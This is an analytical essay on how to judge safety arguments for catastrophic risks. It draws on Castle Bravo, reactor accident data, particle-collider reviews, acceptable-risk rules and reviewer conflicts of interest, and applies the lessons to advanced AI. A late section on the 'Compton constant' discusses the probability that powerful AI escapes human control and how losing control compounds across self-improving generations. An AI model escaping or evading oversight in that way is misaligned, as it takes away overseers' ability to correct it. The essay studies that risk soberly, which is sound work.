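On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the scientists underestimated how much the bomb's new solid fuel would add to the yield, and that about 40% of the lithium in the fuel was the isotope lithium-6. They had assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but it took part in reactions they had not accounted for.

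Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. It overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, according to *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). A Japanese fisherman whose boat was nearby died.

Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory. More precise figures for lithium-6 would not have helped them. The case shows that able physicists can leave out something important even when they know the stakes are high. The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition had warned of this kind of omission.

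But one accident can't show how often such predictions are wrong. People remember Castle Bravo because it went wrong, while many other tests went roughly as planned. The prediction was also off by a factor of only two or three, and such errors do not always increase the danger. In April 1954 another bomb in the same series yielded about a tenth of a megaton, when its designers had expected a full megaton.

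#### Reactor accidents

Nuclear power is the closest thing we have to a real test of small calculated probabilities, because engineers publish estimates for reactors that then run for decades. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and add up their expected frequencies. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) gives typical results of one core-damage accident in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. A large early release of radioactivity should be about ten times rarer.

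By then, the world's reactors had run for about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. There had been three core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima counts separately. Even the highest estimate implied only 1 to 1.5 such accidents. The expected number of large radioactive releases should have been about 0.1, but there were two to four, again depending on how one counts Fukushima.

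Sornette and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small to support broad conclusions. If the true rate of core damage were one in 10,000 reactor-years, there would still be an 8–19% chance of three or more accidents. Bad luck explains the releases less well, since the chance of even two would have been only about 1%. But Chernobyl had a Soviet design unlike the reactors that the estimates covered. Excluding it leaves one accident with a large release, and the chance of that was roughly one in ten.

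To get more data, Sornette and colleagues also compared predicted losses with 99 actual accidents and incidents, most far smaller. Events costing more than a billion dollars happened about 100 times as often as the older risk studies implied. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reviewed other statistical studies and reported that nearly all had found large underestimates of risk.

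Safety analysts reply that the comparison is unfair, because many of the estimates covered only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not justify treating the results as the total risk, since an estimate that leaves out tsunamis is accurate only if tsunamis add little to the risk. Sornette and colleagues add that the analyses treated each reactor separately, whereas a tsunami can hit several at once.

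The reactor data are probably the best guide of these records to safety cases for AI, because they concern large engineered systems that people operate. They suggest that estimates around one in 10,000 can be several times too low, and perhaps a hundred times too low for the costliest accidents. They don't show how far to trust an estimate of one in a billion. The comparison is also limited because reactor engineers had accidents to learn from.

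### What survivors can infer

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists as faulty the argument that a small drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. A drone that crashed on 3% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 flights without a crash. Disasters that kill everyone pose a further problem, because no one would survive to observe a bad record.

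*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how this distorts estimates. Suppose 100 planets like the Earth each had a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in its past, and intelligent life still appeared on 10% of the planets that had one and on all the others. Then 55 planets would have intelligent life, and only five of those would have had an eruption. Scientists who estimated the chance of an eruption from those 55 planets' histories would get 9% instead of 50%. If eruptions always prevented intelligent life, their histories would contain no eruptions, however common they were.

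Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) applied this reasoning to the collider reviews. The Earth's survival does not by itself show that cosmic rays do not trigger vacuum decay, because even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to consider the question would live in a region that had escaped so far.

They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. The other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. These observations limit how often those disasters can happen, but not how often vacuum decay can, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy us at the moment we could first see it.

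For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region survives for time *t* is *e*^(−t/τ). If disasters were frequent, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by this chance. They found that a planet as late as the Earth would be very surprising if τ were short, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. The Brookhaven panel had suggested that natural collisions trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing the natural rate by 1,000 gave an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators.

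Adrian Kent soon corrected their correction in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. He pointed out that the calculation works only for disasters that would have ruined the region even before the planet formed. A black hole that passed by before the solar system existed would probably not have stayed. The method therefore fails for black holes and strangelets, but it seems to still work for vacuum decay, which would destroy the region whenever it happened. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, because the factor was only 10 on the panel's most cautious assumptions. Using 10 would weaken the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

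Ord and colleagues treat the failure to account for this selection effect as a proven flaw in the RHIC safety argument. The flaw went unnoticed during the collider's first five years. It mattered mainly for vacuum decay, because people could probably have survived to see the other disasters destroy the Moon or a distant star. The corrected limit doesn't apply to AI, because Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible, and self-improving AI has no natural equivalent to count.

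### Applying the formula to the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues used the formula to examine the safety case for the LHC before its first collisions. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths, roughly the world's population at the time, and left out future generations. For illustration, they assumed society would accept an expected loss of up to 1,000 deaths from running the machine. The chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would then have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

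They supposed that the argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought generous. Even then, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

This conclusion depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows. Ord and colleagues set it at 0.1% in the one-in-a-billion example. At that value, the LHC would pass their test, with 650 expected deaths, but at 1% it would fail, with 6,500. No available evidence could show which value is more accurate. The calculation shows that the safety report lacked an estimate it needed, but not that the collider was too dangerous to run.

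Disaster can still be unlikely when a safety argument is flawed. A bridge will usually stay up even if an engineer finds a mistake in the calculations for it. When a safety argument fails, people have to rely on their other reasons for expecting safety or danger. To cause a disaster, a black hole at the LHC would still have had to form, survive, lose its charge and grow quickly, and physicists had separate reasons to doubt most of those steps. A figure well below 0.15% may therefore be reasonable, but anyone who proposes one has to justify it.

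With self-improving AI, a reviewer has much less other evidence of safety to rely on if the safety argument fails. Many researchers already regard disaster as a serious possibility, so the reviewer's estimate of the risk would then be worryingly high. Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million, and the reviewer sees a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the developer's claim. These inputs are invented, but with similar ones the developer's figure would hardly affect the result, and the reviewer's time would be better spent testing the argument.

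### Whether the method forbids everything

Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, even though no argument that the act is safe can be certain. They point out that nobody has suggested how a falling pencil could destroy the world, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. They also accept some very small probabilities, such as lottery odds below one in a million, which people can calculate reliably.

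This reply works for pencils, but its limits are less clear. Critics of the colliders could describe how a strangelet might consume the Earth, which is enough to break the symmetry. Yet an imaginative physicist can invent a mechanism for almost any new experiment, and Rainer Plaga's radiating black hole seems to have depended on a misused formula. Someone has to decide which mechanisms are plausible enough to review. The formula for overall risk cannot be used to decide this, because one of its inputs, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, already depends on how plausible the mechanism is.

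Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their first example would then be

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still about 100 times the report's figure. A reader who is quite sceptical of the method should therefore still make a large correction.

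### When two arguments are better than one

The best way to reduce the chance of a fatal flaw is to add another argument that would hold if the first one failed. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the original example, this would cut the overall risk from one in a million to about two in a billion.

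The gain depends on how the arguments combine. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, each of which supports the conclusion by itself, from complementary arguments, which are all necessary. Tests and a mathematical proof can be alternative reasons to trust a piece of software. But if a system is safe only when engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list, the arguments about each hazard are complementary. If each complementary argument is 95% reliable, ten of them give only 60% confidence in the whole, and fifty give about 8%.

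*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that this arithmetic can penalize thoroughness, because each extra claim lowers the total even if it makes the case more complete. It suggests giving more credit when two claims support the same conclusion through mechanisms that are different enough.

Alternative arguments may still share a weakness. If two arguments rely on the same assumption, and it has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, they will fail together about 100 times as often as multiplying their separate failure probabilities implies. Adding a third or fourth argument that makes the same assumption will not reduce the risk that the assumption is false.

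Agreement between experts can hide this kind of dependence. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, made before 1973, of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and no one has found an explanation in how the experiments were done. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time are more likely to agree, which suggests that shared expectations or methods influence them.

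Arguments are most credibly independent when they use different theories and data and come from different people. Giddings and Mangano's study of black holes at the LHC does well on theory and data, because a mistake about how black holes decay would not affect their argument from the ages of white dwarf stars.

Their arguments about electric charge and decay are not independent, but here the dependence strengthens the safety case. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably also keep their charge, and the charge argument covers that situation.

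The study's three arguments are less independent in who made them, because the same two physicists made all three and a misconception they shared could affect every one. Other scientists reviewed CERN's safety report, which relied on the study, but checking someone's argument is easier than constructing another and provides a less independent test.

Ord and colleagues, like Kent, recommend a second team to argue against the safety case. They also want other people to repeat the calculations. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely. That seems optimistic, since Bailey notes that scientists can never change all the equipment, methods, theory and people between checks.

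They also suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents, where these exist. Reactor accidents show the limits of this. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of a serious accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the most extreme losses became relatively more common. Fukushima, in March 2011, accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their records. An engineer who had looked only at typical accidents before then would have seen steady improvement.

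## Formal analysis: what risk is acceptable and what waiting is worth

Even when the probability of disaster is reliably known, someone has to decide what probability is low enough to launch. The collider reviewers never did this. Kent tried to work it out from the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

### Counting expected deaths

Dar and colleagues had bounded the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC at 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so the bound allows up to

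2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

The weakest of the Brookhaven panel's lunar bounds allows 60,000 expected deaths, and the strongest allows about an eighth of a death. Kent argued that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. He thought the government would never have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

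Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent's defence relies on two assumptions standard in risk analysis: a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average loss, and killing a million people is at least a million times as bad as killing one. Anyone who thinks a risk as large as the bound is more acceptable than 120 certain deaths has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

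Kent then compared the bound with British rules for nuclear waste sites. As he read them, operators had to keep reducing the risk until the chance of an accident that kills about five people was below one in a million per year. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. To match it, an accident that kills 6 billion people must have an annual probability below

5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

Spread over ten years, the bound from Dar and colleagues is about two million times too high, and even the strongest lunar bound is 2,000 times too high.

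Counting future generations makes the limit even stricter. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each living for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent admitted that this step is controversial.

With stakes this large, tiny speculative probabilities can dominate the decision. A chance of one in 10¹⁶ of losing 10¹⁷ lives counts as ten expected deaths, yet nobody can tell such a chance from one a thousand times smaller. The same problem affects the benefits. Kent conceded that a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many future lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would avoid the problem, but then a developer could divide a dangerous project into steps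 whose individual risks fall below it.

This objection is strong against a limit of 10⁻²². If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹⁹ to meet that limit, and no reviewer could show that. The objection is weak when the estimated risk is several per cent, as many researchers believe it is for AI.

### Four rules applied to a collider

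Kent wanted people to agree on a fixed ceiling on risk before anyone proposed an experiment, but choosing one is difficult. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid wipes us out, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. The bound from Dar and colleagues narrowly fails this test, and the strongest lunar bound passes easily. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

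Cost-benefit analysis sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk, because a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at a loss of $600 trillion, which he considered conservative. For illustration, he supposed that RHIC had a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing it. The expected cost is then $60 million a year, which could outweigh scientific benefits that nobody had measured. With the bound from Dar and colleagues, the expected cost is at most $1.2 million a year, a small sum for such a machine. The verdict therefore depends on the probability, which people disputed.

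A third rule is to reduce the risk as far as practicable. British safety law requires employers to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Kent thought more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk. Under this rule, Brookhaven would have had to do that work first and could then have started the collider. But a risk can remain intolerable even after all practicable precautions, so the British waste rules also set a ceiling on risk.

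The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, holds that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures. It would have supported a safety review of the RHIC particle collider but not necessarily a ban. The strong form forbids an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. It would have stopped RHIC unless regulators accepted theoretical arguments as proof. It also gives no guidance when forbidding the activity is dangerous too, as it may be if AI could prevent other disasters.

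A ceiling combined with a duty to reduce the risk seems the most workable of these. Officials can tell in advance what result would stop the project, and developers have to keep reducing the risk even if the project passes.

### What a year's delay can buy

People usually apply these rules to a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can often wait. Option value is the benefit of waiting when a launch cannot be undone and waiting brings information.

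Suppose a safe launch is worth 100 units, a disaster is worth −1,000, and cancelling is worth zero. The system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A year of testing loses 5 units by delaying the benefits. Each year's testing detects a dangerous system 80% of the time and never rejects a safe one. The developer cancels if testing finds danger, and otherwise can launch or test for another year.

Launching now has an expected value of (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45. After a year of testing, the chance of launching a dangerous system falls to 1%, and the expected value rises to 95 − 10 − 5 = 80.

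| Planned years of testing | Chance of launching a dangerous system | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45 |
| 1 | 1% | 80 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 83.2 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 80.0 |

The benefit of another year of testing is the chance that the system is dangerous, times the chance that the test detects the danger, times the loss a dangerous system would cause. This comes to 40 units in the first year and about 8 in the second. In the third year it is less than 2, which is smaller than the loss from the delay, so the developer should launch if the system passes two years of testing.

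Waiting is worth much less if the tests are poor. If they caught only 5% of dangerous systems, even the first year of waiting would gain 2.5 units and lose 5. Waiting gains nothing if the developer would launch regardless of the test results. The example also assumes that each year's tests can find dangers that earlier ones missed. If they all miss the same dangers, the second year brings further losses without making the launch safer.

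### The case for haste

A delay might reduce the benefits by far more than 5%. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay might result in up to 62 million preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and who may die in surgery but will soon die without it.

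His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

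A second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Take a starting risk of 20%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately. At 10% a year the best wait is about eight months, and at 50% it is 2.6 years. At 90% it falls to 1.3 years because the work is soon done. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

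In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, society should accept a risk of up to 35% when γ is just above 1, but only 4.9% when γ is 2. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. The strongest case for haste is medical, because if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth and a γ of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%.

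Bostrom's result changes greatly if future people count. The 62 million deaths are about 0.8% of the people now alive. Counting only the lives of people now alive, and counting them equally, makes a year's delay worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives count equally too, a reduction of less than one in a billion would justify the same delay. Bostrom deliberately left future people out and does not claim that his models settle policy.

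Jones found that giving more weight to the future can also favour AI. If every later generation lives longer, risks above 90% are acceptable in his model. But that result comes from comparing launching with never launching, and launching a year later would still bring most of those benefits. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk. He adds that, in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view many people would reject.

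Bostrom's formula also overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year so that people have 40 more years to live on average, but the actual rate is about 0.8%. Using the actual rate lengthens the 2.6-year wait to more than four years. Bostrom accepts that a much longer wait could make sense if medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence.

He is more persuasive about how a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful developers, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI ability afterwards. But these dangers depend on how governments design a pause, and a short pause by a developer with a clear lead would avoid most of them.

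### When several parties can launch

The models above have a single decision-maker. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined the case where several parties can each launch alone. Suppose the parties all want the best for everyone but make independent errors in estimating the value of a launch. If its true value is negative, any party that launches will be one that has overestimated it.

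Let *p* be the chance that one party wrongly judges a harmful launch to be worthwhile. All *N* parties hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody launches is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has a 15.9% chance of judging the launch worthwhile. The chance of a launch is 29% with two parties, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though each party's own chance of misjudging it stays the same.

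A majority vote among the five parties would approve the launch only 3% of the time. If a vote is impossible, each party can demand stronger evidence before launching. Under the paper's assumptions, a party that knows three others could also launch should launch only if it estimates the launch's value at more than 1, instead of more than 0. The parties can also share their evidence, though they may still disagree.

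By the same calculation, if any of five parties can veto a launch whose true value is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly do so. An international body in which every state has a veto would prevent more of the harmful launches but also more of the beneficial ones.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often benefited society. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar point about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. They reply that past societies may have suppressed independent action too much, and that the curse partly corrected that bias. This seems plausible for leaks and unpopular ideas, but the argument is much weaker for a launch that could kill everyone, because one mistake can outweigh any number of successes.

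The model also assumes that the parties make independent errors. If they all rely on the same flawed safety argument, adding more parties increases the danger less, but a vote also gives less protection.

### If a rival will launch anyway

A developer might argue that refusing is pointless because a less careful rival will launch instead. Let *a* be the risk of disaster if the developer launches, *b* the risk if the rival does, and *q* the chance that the rival launches after the developer refuses. Refusing leaves a risk of *q* × *b*, so launching is safer only if

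a < q × b

If the developer's system carries a 5% risk and the rival has a 60% chance of launching should the developer refuse, launching is safer than refusing only if the rival's system carries a risk above 8.3%. If both systems carry a 5% risk, refusing lowers the total risk to 3%. Even if the rival is certain to launch, refusing raises the danger only if the rival's system is riskier than the developer's.

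The inequality also assumes that the developer's launch would stop the rival's. If the rival launches regardless, the world faces both risks. The rival's risk may fall if the rival needs another two years to launch and safety research continues in the meantime. The developer's launch could make the rival hurry.

Some rivals may really be more dangerous. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that people who care only about their own survival should rationally take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. But each side can tell itself that the other is the more reckless one, and they cannot both be right. If both act on that belief, both launch, even though an agreement that each could verify might have stopped them.

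People can also misjudge whether there is a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat decided to keep quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought German scientists were probably building a bomb, and this helped start Britain's bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

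### The Compton constant

Applying any of these rules to AI requires an estimate of the risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "Compton constant", the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The name refers to Compton's reported limit for the Trinity test, although the paper calls that story apocryphal and gives the limit as three in 100,000, ten times the reported figure.

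In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that companies have to calculate the threat as a percentage and cannot just say "we feel good about it". His own calculation gave 90%. He hopes that if several companies agree on a figure, it will create the political will for global safety rules.

Under the paper's approach, a developer would test how often weaker AI systems successfully supervise stronger ones under realistic training and control conditions, then use the results to calculate the chance that supervision fails. So far the team has tried this only on fairly simple games. A developer would also have to show that the test results apply to systems more capable than any it has tested, and a reviewer would still have to allow for flaws in the method. Someone would also have to set a maximum acceptable probability of failure before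 the estimate could be grounds for stopping a launch.

A ceiling for one launch would not be enough for self-improving AI, where each generation is a new chance to lose control. If the chance of permanent loss is *p* each time, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the probability of still being in control after *t* years is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each generation carries a 1% risk of losing control and a new generation arrives every six months, the cumulative risk reaches 50% in about 34 years. If the risk per generation is 10%, it reaches 50% in just over three years.

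## Evidence on reviewers who gain from a yes

Applying any rule about acceptable risk requires an estimate of the risk, and the people best able to produce one often want the project to go ahead. They may still be honest and right. The question is how much their stake in the project should lower other people's trust in their estimate.

### Who reviewed the colliders

Brookhaven's director chose the four members of the 1999 panel. None worked for the laboratory, but all were particle or nuclear physicists with some connection to the subject. Wit Busza of MIT led one of the experiments that would use RHIC. Jack Sandweiss of Yale had helped lead a search for strangelets at Brookhaven's older accelerator, and Robert Jaffe of MIT had worked out much of the theory of strange matter. Frank Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study, had already told readers of *Scientific American* that a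 strangelet disaster was not plausible, so he would have had to contradict himself publicly to reach any other finding.

| Review | Reviewers | Who chose them | Stake in the result | Who checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, 1999 | Four physicists from universities and an institute | Brookhaven's director | One led a RHIC experiment; all worked in related fields | Journal referees, and volunteers such as Kent |
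| Dar and colleagues, 1999 | Three theorists working at CERN | Themselves | CERN planned similar collisions | Journal referees |
| CERN group, 2008 | Four CERN theorists and one from Moscow | CERN | The LHC was CERN's main project | Five outside physicists, for CERN's policy committee |

The checks were weaker than they look. The Brookhaven report came out in a journal in October 2000, four months after RHIC's first collisions. At CERN, Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote the study of stable black holes and belonged to the group that relied on it. The five outside physicists included a Nobel laureate, Gerard 't Hooft, but another was helping to build a detector for the LHC.

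CERN would have struggled to find experts with no connection to it. *The Black Hole Case* cites CERN's boast that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. The paper adds that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in not being killed by a black hole.

### The case against self-review

In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the legal scholar Eric Johnson argued that a government agency should not decide whether its own experiment is safe enough. He points out that American regulators often act when a private activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet the Department of Energy started the particle collider RHIC after a report that called it comfortable that the chance of destroying the Earth was below one in 10,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the RHIC figure was an upper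 limit from one argument among several, but it does show how much more risk an agency may tolerate in its own experiments.

His main explanation is moral hazard, where one person gets the benefit of a decision and others bear much of the risk. He gives the example of the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the shuttle's upper deck during re-entry to watch the view. Mullane's seat was below, next to the escape hatch he was supposed to open in an emergency. This put Mullane and the rest of the crew in more danger, and the others gained nothing from it. Similarly, physicists who start a collider would die with everyone else in a disaster, but they get far more of the benefit than the other people who share the risk.

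Agencies also try to survive, and their staff have careers to protect. Johnson quotes Samuel Goudsmit, who ran Brookhaven's physics department in the 1950s and wanted to keep physicists off its accelerator if their temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit". Johnson infers that anyone there who took the risk of a catastrophe seriously could expect trouble. The remark is weak evidence for that, since it was made four decades before the RHIC review, but the pressure he describes is common in large organizations.

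He then lists errors of judgement that can mislead even well-meaning reviewers:

- Myopia makes the immediate loss of a programme weigh more than a disaster years away.
- Probability neglect leads people to worry about certain losses and overlook larger, uncertain ones.
- Optimism leads them to assume that someone will find a cheap fix later.
- Availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, makes an unprecedented disaster seem unreal.
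- Overconfidence affects experts more than other people.

This psychological evidence is weaker than the argument about incentives, because some of these errors can also exaggerate a danger. For instance, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used "probability neglect" mostly for people who picture a horrible outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. Career and financial interests more predictably bias someone toward approval when their project depends on a yes.

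Johnson's historical examples have the same problem. He recounts that Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer at first rejected the idea that uranium could split. But this led Fermi to miss a great discovery, so overconfidence explains his mistake better than self-interest does. A better example is Arthur Compton's decision in 1942 to let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under a football stand in Chicago. Compton did not tell the university's president, later explaining that the president would have had to say no and that this would have been the wrong answer.

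Two critics of the RHIC review proposed different remedies. Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe*, wanted a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Adrian Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate about its risks, and research on those risks to start long before the machine was ready.

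### What physicists can say in reply

Outsiders may be independent but still wrong. Rainer Plaga's warning about the LHC seems to have depended on a misused formula, and a board of laypeople might not have noticed the error. Physicists also have reasons to be careful, because a bad safety argument on such a public question would damage their reputations, and a physicist who proved that a collider was dangerous would become famous.

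Publication also helps because it let Kent correct the Brookhaven panel. Johnson notes that the panel and the CERN team also found substantial weaknesses in each other's papers, even though both thought RHIC was safe.

This reply is convincing about errors in calculation but less so about judgement, because no equation determines how large a safety margin to demand or which objections deserve more work. Publication protects people only if critics have time to respond before the launch. Fear of losing one's reputation is a poor deterrent against the worst mistake, since nobody would be left to assign blame.

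### Measured effects in medicine and auditing

The collider record is too small to show whether a stake changed anyone's conclusion, but medicine has enough studies to measure the effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, pooled comparisons of company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 out of 100 other studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

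The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Companies may get better results partly because they test more promising drugs or compare them with weak alternatives, so the ratio does not measure bias alone. Still, these findings suggest that a reader who checks only a study's methods can miss the sponsor's influence.

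An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence about cause. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a new system in which the researchers chose the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses the experiment as an analogy for audits of AI. The researchers made several changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about an unprecedented catastrophe.

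### The night before Challenger

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at one in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about one in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, which was close to the engineers' figure.

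The engineers also depended on the shuttle for their jobs, so a stake in the programme cannot explain the whole difference. But the managers were responsible for the schedule and the budget, and Feynman suspected that they claimed the shuttle was nearly perfect partly to keep government money coming.

At an ordinary pre-launch review, contractors had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, told the presidential commission that the night before the launch, they had to prove that it was not ready. They could not, because they had very little data on how the seals behaved in such cold. The lack of evidence therefore counted in favour of launching. Thiokol was negotiating a new contract with NASA at the time.

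In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan doubted that the managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. She argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal because shuttles kept returning safely. If she is right, removing people with a financial interest would not have been enough, because the review also needed someone who had not got used to the damage.

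### AI companies that ask to slow down

AI companies have a far larger financial stake than the physicists had. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May 2026 and filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public. On 4 June it called for a way for leading developers to slow down or pause together, and on 9 June it released two new models.

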